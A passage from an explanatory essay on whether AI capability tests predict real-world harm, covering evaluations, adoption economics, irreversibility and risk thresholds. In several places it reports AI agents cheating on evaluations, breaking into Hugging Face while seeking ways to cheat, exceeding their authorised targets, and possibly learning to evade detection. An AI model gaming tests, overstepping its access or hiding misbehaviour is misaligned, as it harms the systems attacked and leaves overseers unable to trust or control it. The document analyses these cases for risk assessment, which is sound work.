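METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But that rule may understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared.

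The cheating was more informative about the risk of break-ins than any of the three numbers. Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test. METR had found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring caught Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice worse misbehaviour. But in July, OpenAI was slow to notice agents attacking its own network.

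Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the model got two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

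The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings. At "high", the setting that produced 99.9 per cent, Astra scored only 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness, so the software mattered even more than the gap between the headline scores suggests. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. Still, the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent on the same harness is very large.

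The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the higher score is probably better for predicting effects, because customers and attackers will use whatever software works best. Neither score is much evidence of performance outside the games, which ARC Prize itself describes as closed-ended and predictable in a way the real world is not.

### Much more code, a little more software

Software development is one of the few fields in which researchers have followed AI's effects from the task to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because some developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations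 of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the main measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. A value of 0 would mean that extra code could not make up for missing human effort at all, while above 1 it could largely replace it. In their model, if human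 effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which AI multiplies the earlier stage's output, and θ measures how much the next stage depends on that output. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 per cent.

More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

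The study was not a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy. The researchers checked for this by looking at two non-AI tools, and found very small effects. They could see only public projects, so they missed most software that companies write for themselves. The adopters in the study had all started by the end of 2025, and later agents may do more of the reviewing.

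Commits do not measure capability directly either. But the effect on commits grew with each generation of tools and followed the release of major new models, so progress in capability predicted more coding, though it predicted much less accurately how much software people would use.

Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI on code they knew well, yet believed they had been faster, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. METR's later estimates do not establish whether AI now saves them time.

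Adoption by firms has also been slower than progress on tests. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Census Bureau. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months since late 2024, a rate at which they would quadruple in eight. The comparison is lopsided because time horizons can grow indefinitely, while the share of firms can't pass 100 per cent. The share also doesn't show how much each firm uses AI, since a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as one that lets agents run its accounts.

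### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI models do better than experts on some written biology tests, which has led to fears that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the internet without AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the experiments, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

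Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial had only nine successes, too few to show that AI made no difference. Because people rarely succeeded without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasters were badly wrong about how many people would succeed, but the trial doesn't rule out their expectation that AI would roughly double the rate.

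There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

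The models in the trial were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and newer ones may help more. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain. The trial is good reason not to treat a high score on a written biology test as a measure of what a beginner can do, though it can't show how large the risk is now.

### Did the cyber tests give a successful warning?

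For cyberattacks, a test did give a warning before the event. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack's 32 steps include stealing passwords, moving between machines and taking data from a protected database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026)). AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May, a newer version had completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

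AISI qualified this result because the network had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and AISI had already given the model access. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Some of the press found this reassuring. Quinn reported in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the model struggled with complex, realistic attacks.

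The agents that broke into Hugging Face three months later were OpenAI's rather than Mythos Preview, but they found their own way into the network of a company that was able to detect and stop them. AISI's result was therefore right as a warning about what leading models could soon do, and perhaps too cautious.

AISI's test was less useful for predicting who would attack. AISI had told its model to attack and was worried about people who would do the same, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. AISI sensibly advised possible victims to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. But OpenAI most needed to act, and it kept running hacking tests without adequate containment. AISI's warning may have prevented other attacks, but there would be no record of them.

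Evidence from outside the tests also suggests that models had become much better at hacking, though the effect of that improvement is hard to separate from the effect of spending. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious software flaws reported by 21 organisations and found that the number was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits to find flaws in their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

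Testing the leading model can also provide early warning of abilities that will soon be available in models people can download. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders in cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. If that pattern holds, defenders have less than a year between a warning and widespread access to similar abilities. AISI doesn't know whether open models will match the leaders' latest jump in ability as quickly.

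### When does a score carry over?

Capability tests seem to predict real-world effects best when little else has to change, when one actor is enough, and when the system already has the access it needs. A hacker can attack a target that is already online without anyone's approval, whereas a software release depends on reviewers, managers and customers.

In the biology trial, one person could do the work alone and the researchers supplied the laboratory, but the models made little measurable difference because participants still had to do delicate work by hand. This suggests that a model's effect depends more on how many other things must change than on how many people must be involved. But this rule is based on only a few cases, and their outcomes were known before anyone proposed it.

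Agents can obtain access that nobody granted, as they did in July, so testers also need to know whether an agent can get access for itself and whether it will try. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

That may be real progress, but the result comes from the company's own test. METR had warned in June that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen Sol reason about the test environment.

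### Why incident counts are biased too

To check whether tests predict harm, researchers also need a reliable record of harm. Incident counts depend on what people detect, what they disclose and what the press finds interesting, and all three can change while the number of actual incidents stays the same.

In Epoch AI's figures, the number of software flaws that organisations reported rose in April and May because people searched harder. Most of the flaws had already been there, some for years. Counts of misbehaving agents also depend on how hard people look. A company that watches its agents closely will record more incidents than a careless one, and so may look more dangerous. If agents learned to hide what they do, the count would fall.

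Companies also control much of what becomes public. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on confidential information. A near miss inside a company may never reach an outside database.

Some incident databases rely on press reports, so a rise in recorded incidents since the Hugging Face attack would be weak evidence that agents had become more dangerous. Even the 80 known incidents that Rob Bonta cited when he sued OpenAI are hard to interpret without knowing how many agents the company was running and how many incidents it missed.

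## What changes when harm falls on others or cannot be undone?

Even a perfect record of incidents would describe only harm that had already happened. Often that harm can still be put right. If an AI agent sends 900 households the wrong bill, the supplier can refund them and correct the agent before it bills anyone else. But some harms cannot be undone, and people who could prevent a harm have less reason to do so when it will fall on others.

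### The value of waiting

Economists studying wilderness developed the standard way to value a delay. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry considered irreversible choices such as whether to clear a forest before anyone knows what it is worth. An owner who waits can learn whether the forest holds valuable species and still clear it later. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines "quasi-option value" as the expected gain from waiting, compared with the better of the two choices the owner could commit to today. The gain exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

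Suppose an electricity supplier can let an AI agent run its network for the next two years, which would save £10 million a year. There is a probability of 0.2 that the agent has a hidden fault. If it does, in the second year it will save nothing and cause blackouts that cost £60 million, unless the supplier withdraws it first. But the supplier will close its old control room when the agent takes over, so it won't be able to withdraw the agent. Alternatively, the supplier can spend the first year testing the agent on a simulated network, which would reveal any fault.

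In millions of pounds, the expected values are:

- Deploy now: 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6
- Wait, and deploy only if the tests find no fault: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting gives up £10 million of savings and avoids an expected loss of £12 million. The quasi-option value is the difference, £2 million. The answer changes if the supplier can withdraw the agent or if the tests are useless.

| Situation | Deploy now | Wait |
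| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier can't withdraw the agent, and tests reveal any fault | 6 | 8 |
| The supplier can withdraw the agent as soon as a fault appears | 18 | 8 |
| The supplier can't withdraw the agent, and tests reveal nothing | 6 | 0 |

If the supplier can withdraw the agent in time, it should deploy now and learn from what happens. Doing so is worth £10 million more than its best option when it can't withdraw the agent, so it should be willing to pay up to £10 million to keep the old control room open.

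In the last row, the supplier learns nothing in a year. Deploying then would have an expected value of 8 − 12 = −4, so if it waited it would never deploy, and waiting is worth nothing. A pause in which nobody learns anything is hard to defend on these grounds, unless the technology is not worth deploying at all. That would be the case here if the blackouts cost more than £90 million.

### When somebody else pays

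These figures count everyone's gains and losses. Suppose instead that the supplier keeps all the savings but bears only a share, s, of the cost of the blackouts. In £ million, deploying is then worth 18 − 12s to the supplier, and waiting is still worth 8. The supplier will deploy if s is below about 83 per cent (10/12), even though society as a whole would do better if it waited. If it pays for half the damage, for example, deploying is worth £12 million to it, twice the value to society.

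The 83 per cent figure also depends on who gets the benefits. If half the savings went to customers through lower bills, the supplier would deploy only if it bore less than about 42 per cent of the harm.

A court could make the supplier pay for all the damage, but it can't collect more than the supplier owns. A supplier worth £40 million can lose at most two-thirds of the £60 million in damage, and it will deploy even if the law makes it fully liable. The threat of a lawsuit therefore helps less as the possible harm grows.

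In practice, effects on others may matter more than the value of waiting (quasi-option value). The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

The calculation also does not account for who had a say. Deployment is worth £6 million whether or not the customers agreed to risk a blackout. The complaint in the password story was that there was no such agreement.

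### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Their model has four main assumptions:

- A new technology improves faster than the old one, and any industry can use it.
- It may turn out to have disastrous uses. Nobody knows in advance, but the longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming.
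- In a disaster, each industry using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how productive the technology has become.
- Some of those industries then find that they can't switch back.

An industry should adopt the technology once

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if the industry is stuck with it

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the industry can't switch back. The supplier's choice has the same form, with 10 on the left and 0.2 × 60 on the right.

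Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly, in the industries where a disaster would do least damage, and typically speed up as people become confident that none is coming. In their illustration, they set μ at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters too. They set λ at 5 per cent and η at 50 per cent, with damage ranging from one to five times an industry's output. μ would fall to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Adoption across the whole economy should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

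If the technology adds 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should take longer for a better technology because it would do more damage in a disaster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. By the model's formula, the faster-growing technology should enter its first industry sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but take longer to reach the most dangerous ones. Where the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

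Firms in the model adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use it. A single tax on all users can slow adoption but can't change its order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest adding a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk industries choose freely and high-risk ones have to wait until a set date.

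The Census Bureau reports that 22 per cent of American firms use AI, which is far ahead of either path, although the model counts industries rather than firms. The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge, so the gap doesn't show that firms have been reckless.

Two of the model's assumptions are also open to question. The first is that damage grows in proportion to capability. This is plausible for misuse, since a better writer produces better propaganda, but a more capable agent might cause fewer accidents. The second is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. If people learn mainly by using the technology, waiting is worth less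 and small early experiments are worth more.

### Evidence that arrives in time

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people have adjusted their lives to the technology, and businesses that profit from it resist change.

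When harm is irreversible, controlling a technology later may be useless as well as expensive. Observed consequences are normally the best evidence of what a technology does, but here they arrive too late, so people who want to prevent the harm have to rely on capability tests, limited trials or comparisons with other technologies.

Capability tests can be run earliest, but some predict effects on people better than others. The best ones measure the step just before the harm, as AISI's simulated network attack did.

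A limited trial costs more than simulation but can reveal more about the agent. Suppose the supplier's simulations reveal nothing, and it puts the agent in charge of a tenth of the network for the first year. That saves £1 million, but if the agent is faulty, the blackouts cost £6 million. The expected value in millions of pounds is 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8, compared with 6 for deploying everywhere. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans recommends such small-scale experiments instead of a pause because they can expose harms while people can still limit the damage.

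The calculation holds only if a tenth of the network is enough to reveal the fault and the harm stays within that tenth. Some faults might appear only when one agent controls everything. Other trials don't stay small, because a developer who gives an open-weight model to a thousand people can't get it back. The agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in were also supposed to stay offline.

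Comparisons with other technologies work best when the harm would happen in a familiar way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new factory process may emit a pollutant whose effects chemists already understand. Agents that steal passwords are similar, since security staff have dealt with human thieves for decades. The article finds control harder in two situations that describe AI fairly well: when the danger depends on how people respond to a technology, and when the technology is a broad, poorly defined set of abilities.

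In the 1970s many people thought nuclear power was too dangerous for anyone to manage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that its safety record has been remarkably good, partly because of layers of backup equipment, careful procedures and the small number of plants. The record is therefore poor evidence that the early warnings were foolish. It is also poor evidence that AI will turn out as well, because anyone with a computer can run an agent.

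Consequences remain useful evidence of risk when a small failure resembles a large one. Nuclear operators and airlines learn about rare disasters from minor faults, and the Hugging Face attack did limited damage but revealed a good deal about how agents cooperate.

Collingridge also advised depending less on foresight. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct, such as systems of many small units rather than a few huge ones. Gans (2024) wants AI adoption to be easier to reverse, as a form of insurance. For the supplier, that means keeping the control room and some people who know how to use it.

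### Delay can also do lasting harm

A pause would also delay benefits, and Gans gives better cancer detection as an example. A patient who dies because a diagnostic tool arrived a year late has suffered an irreversible harm too. In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes two narrower senses, in which a decision removes choices that people would want later or destroys something unique.

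The patient's death is irreversible only in the second sense, because society could still introduce the diagnostic tool the following year. The death counts as a loss from waiting, and such a loss can decide whether to wait. If the supplier's first year of use were worth £15 million instead of £10 million, deploying now would be worth £11 million and waiting would still be worth £8 million. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses, since nobody would be left to choose.

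Waiting can also remove choices. In the OECD's example of global warming, governments that delay may avoid spending money they can't recover, but the warming they allow may be irreversible.

The precautionary principle is meant to settle such cases, but its versions differ greatly. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage because full scientific certainty is lacking. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists, calls for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

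In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weaker version as a truism but rejects the strong version because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives estimates of about 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010, compared with about 4,000 projected cancer deaths over the years from the Chernobyl accident. Similarly, an AI developer that withholds a model able to find software flaws reduces the risk of misuse but leaves the flaws for somebody else to find.

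Sunstein argues that people think the strong principle gives clear advice because they look at only some of the risks. They tend to notice losses from something new more than the benefits they would miss without it, and to fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones. This is much the same problem as the omissions Entman describes in his account of framing. To someone who thinks only of the blackout, the principle will seem to favour a ban on agents, while to someone who thinks only of the patient, it will seem to favour rapid deployment.

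Sunstein's objection is persuasive against a rule that considers risk alone, but it doesn't apply to the supplier's calculation, which puts a value on both sides and can favour either. Sunstein later defended a principle of this kind. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In the 2003 article, he also suggested matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify requiring companies to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

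### How much evidence should a catastrophe need?

The title of Price's (2024) *Big bang, low bar* is his slogan for the rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He had used this rule against Nature's editorial, and he thinks the public needs the slogan as much as "correlation is not causation".

The supplier's choice shows why the rule makes sense. Waiting pays if the probability of a fault multiplied by the cost of the blackouts is more than £10 million. The probability therefore has to be above 1 in 6 if the blackouts would cost £60 million, but only above 1 in 600 if they would cost £6 billion.

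Price also argues, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms investigate many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so Price thinks the people who dismiss it carry the heavier burden, though he doesn't claim to know they are mistaken.

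The hospital comparison supports precautions against AI risk better than it supports stopping AI development. An emergency room can tolerate false alarms because each one takes only some tests and a few hours. By the same reasoning, society should readily fund evaluations, incident reporting and research into how to control AI. Stopping AI development would require a much larger sacrifice, so it needs better evidence, even under Price's rule. Price mostly asks people to take the risk seriously, which is a smaller demand.

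Another problem is that the rule sets no minimum probability. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a huge reward for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however low he estimates the probability that the promise is true, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. If tiny probabilities of enormous harm always count, someone could block any technology by describing a terrible enough disaster.

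Price replies that people should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, which rules out the mugger, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The survey behind Acemoglu and Lensman's figure had a median of about 10 per cent, which is high enough to worry about without a special rule for small probabilities.

The second reply is about whether the 10 per cent figure deserves any trust. No one can check it against past extinctions, and experts can be badly wrong about much narrower questions, as they were about how many beginners would succeed in the biology trial. Price answers that engineers had no large statistical trials before the Challenger disaster either, and that decision-makers often have to use rough estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. That is right, but, as Price acknowledges, the Challenger engineers had designed the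 parts they were worried about, while no one has yet built the AI that people fear most.

When a probability really is tiny, the better answer to the mugger is that either choice could lead to disaster. One can imagine that a new model causes extinction, or that a pause prevents the discovery of a drug that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Without evidence for either story, they give no reason to prefer one course to the other. Price's burden of proof falls on only one side if there is better evidence for one disaster than for the other. For AI, such evidence now includes agents that evade controls, although the step from those agents to extinction is still a matter of argument.

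Price also proposes a rough safety target. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he regards that as the most risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species. The figure shows how far a 10 per cent risk is from normal safety standards, but it can't work as a limit until someone decides what corresponds to a flight, which might be the release of one model, a year of development, or the whole project of building AI.

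### Harms without an event

Some writers think that the worst outcome of AI, unlike the supplier's blackout, might not happen on a particular day. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social, build up until they pass critical thresholds. On this view, the distorted information and concentrated power that Gebru and her colleagues complained about in 2023 could be early stages of the catastrophe that the other side feared.

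In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society through small improvements in AI, without a hostile machine or a single transformative advance. For example, governments and companies might pay less attention to people's wishes as they need fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI can have large effects without a dramatic milestone, but they find this alarming. If they are right, slow diffusion of AI would not prevent this loss of influence.

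The supplier's situation shows how such a loss could become irreversible without anyone choosing it. When the first supplier closes its control room, it can still hire engineers from its neighbours if the agent fails. The tenth supplier can probably do the same. By the time the last one closes, nobody is training engineers, and no supplier can reopen its control room. No supplier has a strong reason to wait, because each closure is reversible when it happens and each supplier bears only a small part of the harm from losing the skill.

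Press coverage and capability tests could both miss this. Each closure is a minor news story, and overreliance was already the type of risk that the press reported least. A capability test measures what one agent can do, but not how many people could still do the job without it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI through its widespread use to people who can't find paid work and can't afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from how society integrates AI and whether people's needs are met, rather than from the technology itself.

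The argument for accumulative risk is difficult to test, because people would grow more dependent on AI whether they were losing control or just using a convenient tool. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, which it says all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, for example if voters demanded limits on AI or companies ran out of customers.

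Experts also disagree about whether a gradual loss would be permanent, even when they describe similar harms. At a panel held by RAND, an American research organisation, Benjamin Boudreaux called AI a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" and thought humanity might never recover. Jonathan Welburn feared generations of harm from concentrated wealth and power, but expected people to recover eventually.

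Kulveit and colleagues want more data, regulation and international coordination. Some of the data would be fairly easy to collect. For example, a regulator could ask every electricity supplier to run its network for a weekend with its AI agent switched off, then publish how many succeeded.

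## How do laws and company policies use capability to judge risk?

A rule meant to prevent harm needs a trigger that people can measure in advance. For AI, governments and companies have mostly chosen the computing power used to train a model or what the model can do in tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these triggers with limits on the risk itself, which are common in other dangerous industries.

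### Compute, capability and risk

| Threshold | What it measures | Best use, according to Koessler and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | A first filter, to find models that need a closer look |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | The main trigger for extra safety measures, or for a pause |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | The basis for deciding where to set capability thresholds |

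Compute is the easiest to measure. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. But this figure doesn't show what the model learned or who will use it.

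Aviation and nuclear power use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an airline whose planes fly three million hours a year would expect one such failure about every 333 years. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, regulators commonly expect companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

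Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they deal directly with harm to society, including people outside the company. Without such thresholds, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

In practice, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model can also choose assumptions that produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out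 the capability at which a model would exceed that level, and test for that capability.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Suppose a government will accept at most 0.001 extra successful biological attacks a year from a new model, or one in a thousand years. Each year 50 groups attempt an attack, and 10 per cent of them would use the model. Without it, a group has a 0.01 per cent chance of success. If p is the chance of success with the model, the limit is reached when

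50 × 0.10 × (p − 0.0001) = 0.001

This gives p = 0.0003, so the model may raise a group's chance of success to 0.03 per cent. The answer changes with access.

| Access | Groups using the model | Highest acceptable chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary release | 5 | 0.03% |
| Safeguards halve the share of groups using it | 2.5 | 0.05% |
| Anyone can download it, and every group does | 50 | 0.012% |

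A model that raised the chance to 0.04 per cent would be acceptable only with the safeguards, even though its capability would be the same without them.

A laboratory could not measure a 0.03 per cent chance directly, because it would expect only one success in about 3,300 attempts. The company therefore needs a risk model, which sets out the steps that lead to harm. If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds 16 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 0.01 per cent of the time. Raising each step's chance to 20 per cent roughly triples the overall chance, to 0.03 per cent. The company could then test how much the AI model helps with each step and base its capability threshold on the results.

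The result is only as accurate as the guesses behind it, including how many groups would attempt an attack. If 500 groups tried instead of 50, the acceptable chance of success would fall to 0.012 per cent, and if only five did, it would rise to 0.21 per cent. A company is unlikely to know which number of groups is closest to the truth.

It also matters where companies start measuring the added risk. If a rival's model has already raised the chance of an attack to 0.03 per cent, a company that measures from there may raise it to 0.05, and the next company may raise it to 0.07. Each stays within the limit, but together the three have added three times the risk the government was willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues warn that such a rule could make companies reckless partly because they expect their competitors to be.

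### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to introduce unprecedented ones. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI published this version without yet specifying the safeguards a Critical model would need.

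In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about such a model. It announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold. A model does so if it meets either of two conditions:

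- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them;
- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a test that used known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page.

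OpenAI released Astra two days later, but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The Critical rating had triggered stronger safeguards, and OpenAI judged that these reduced the risk enough to release the model. As in the worked example, it accepted more capability because fewer people could use it for attacks. But OpenAI gave no figure for the risk it was willing to accept, so outsiders can't check whether the safeguards were sufficient.

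In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect misuse and applies stricter rules to suspicious accounts, which should make repeated attempts harder.

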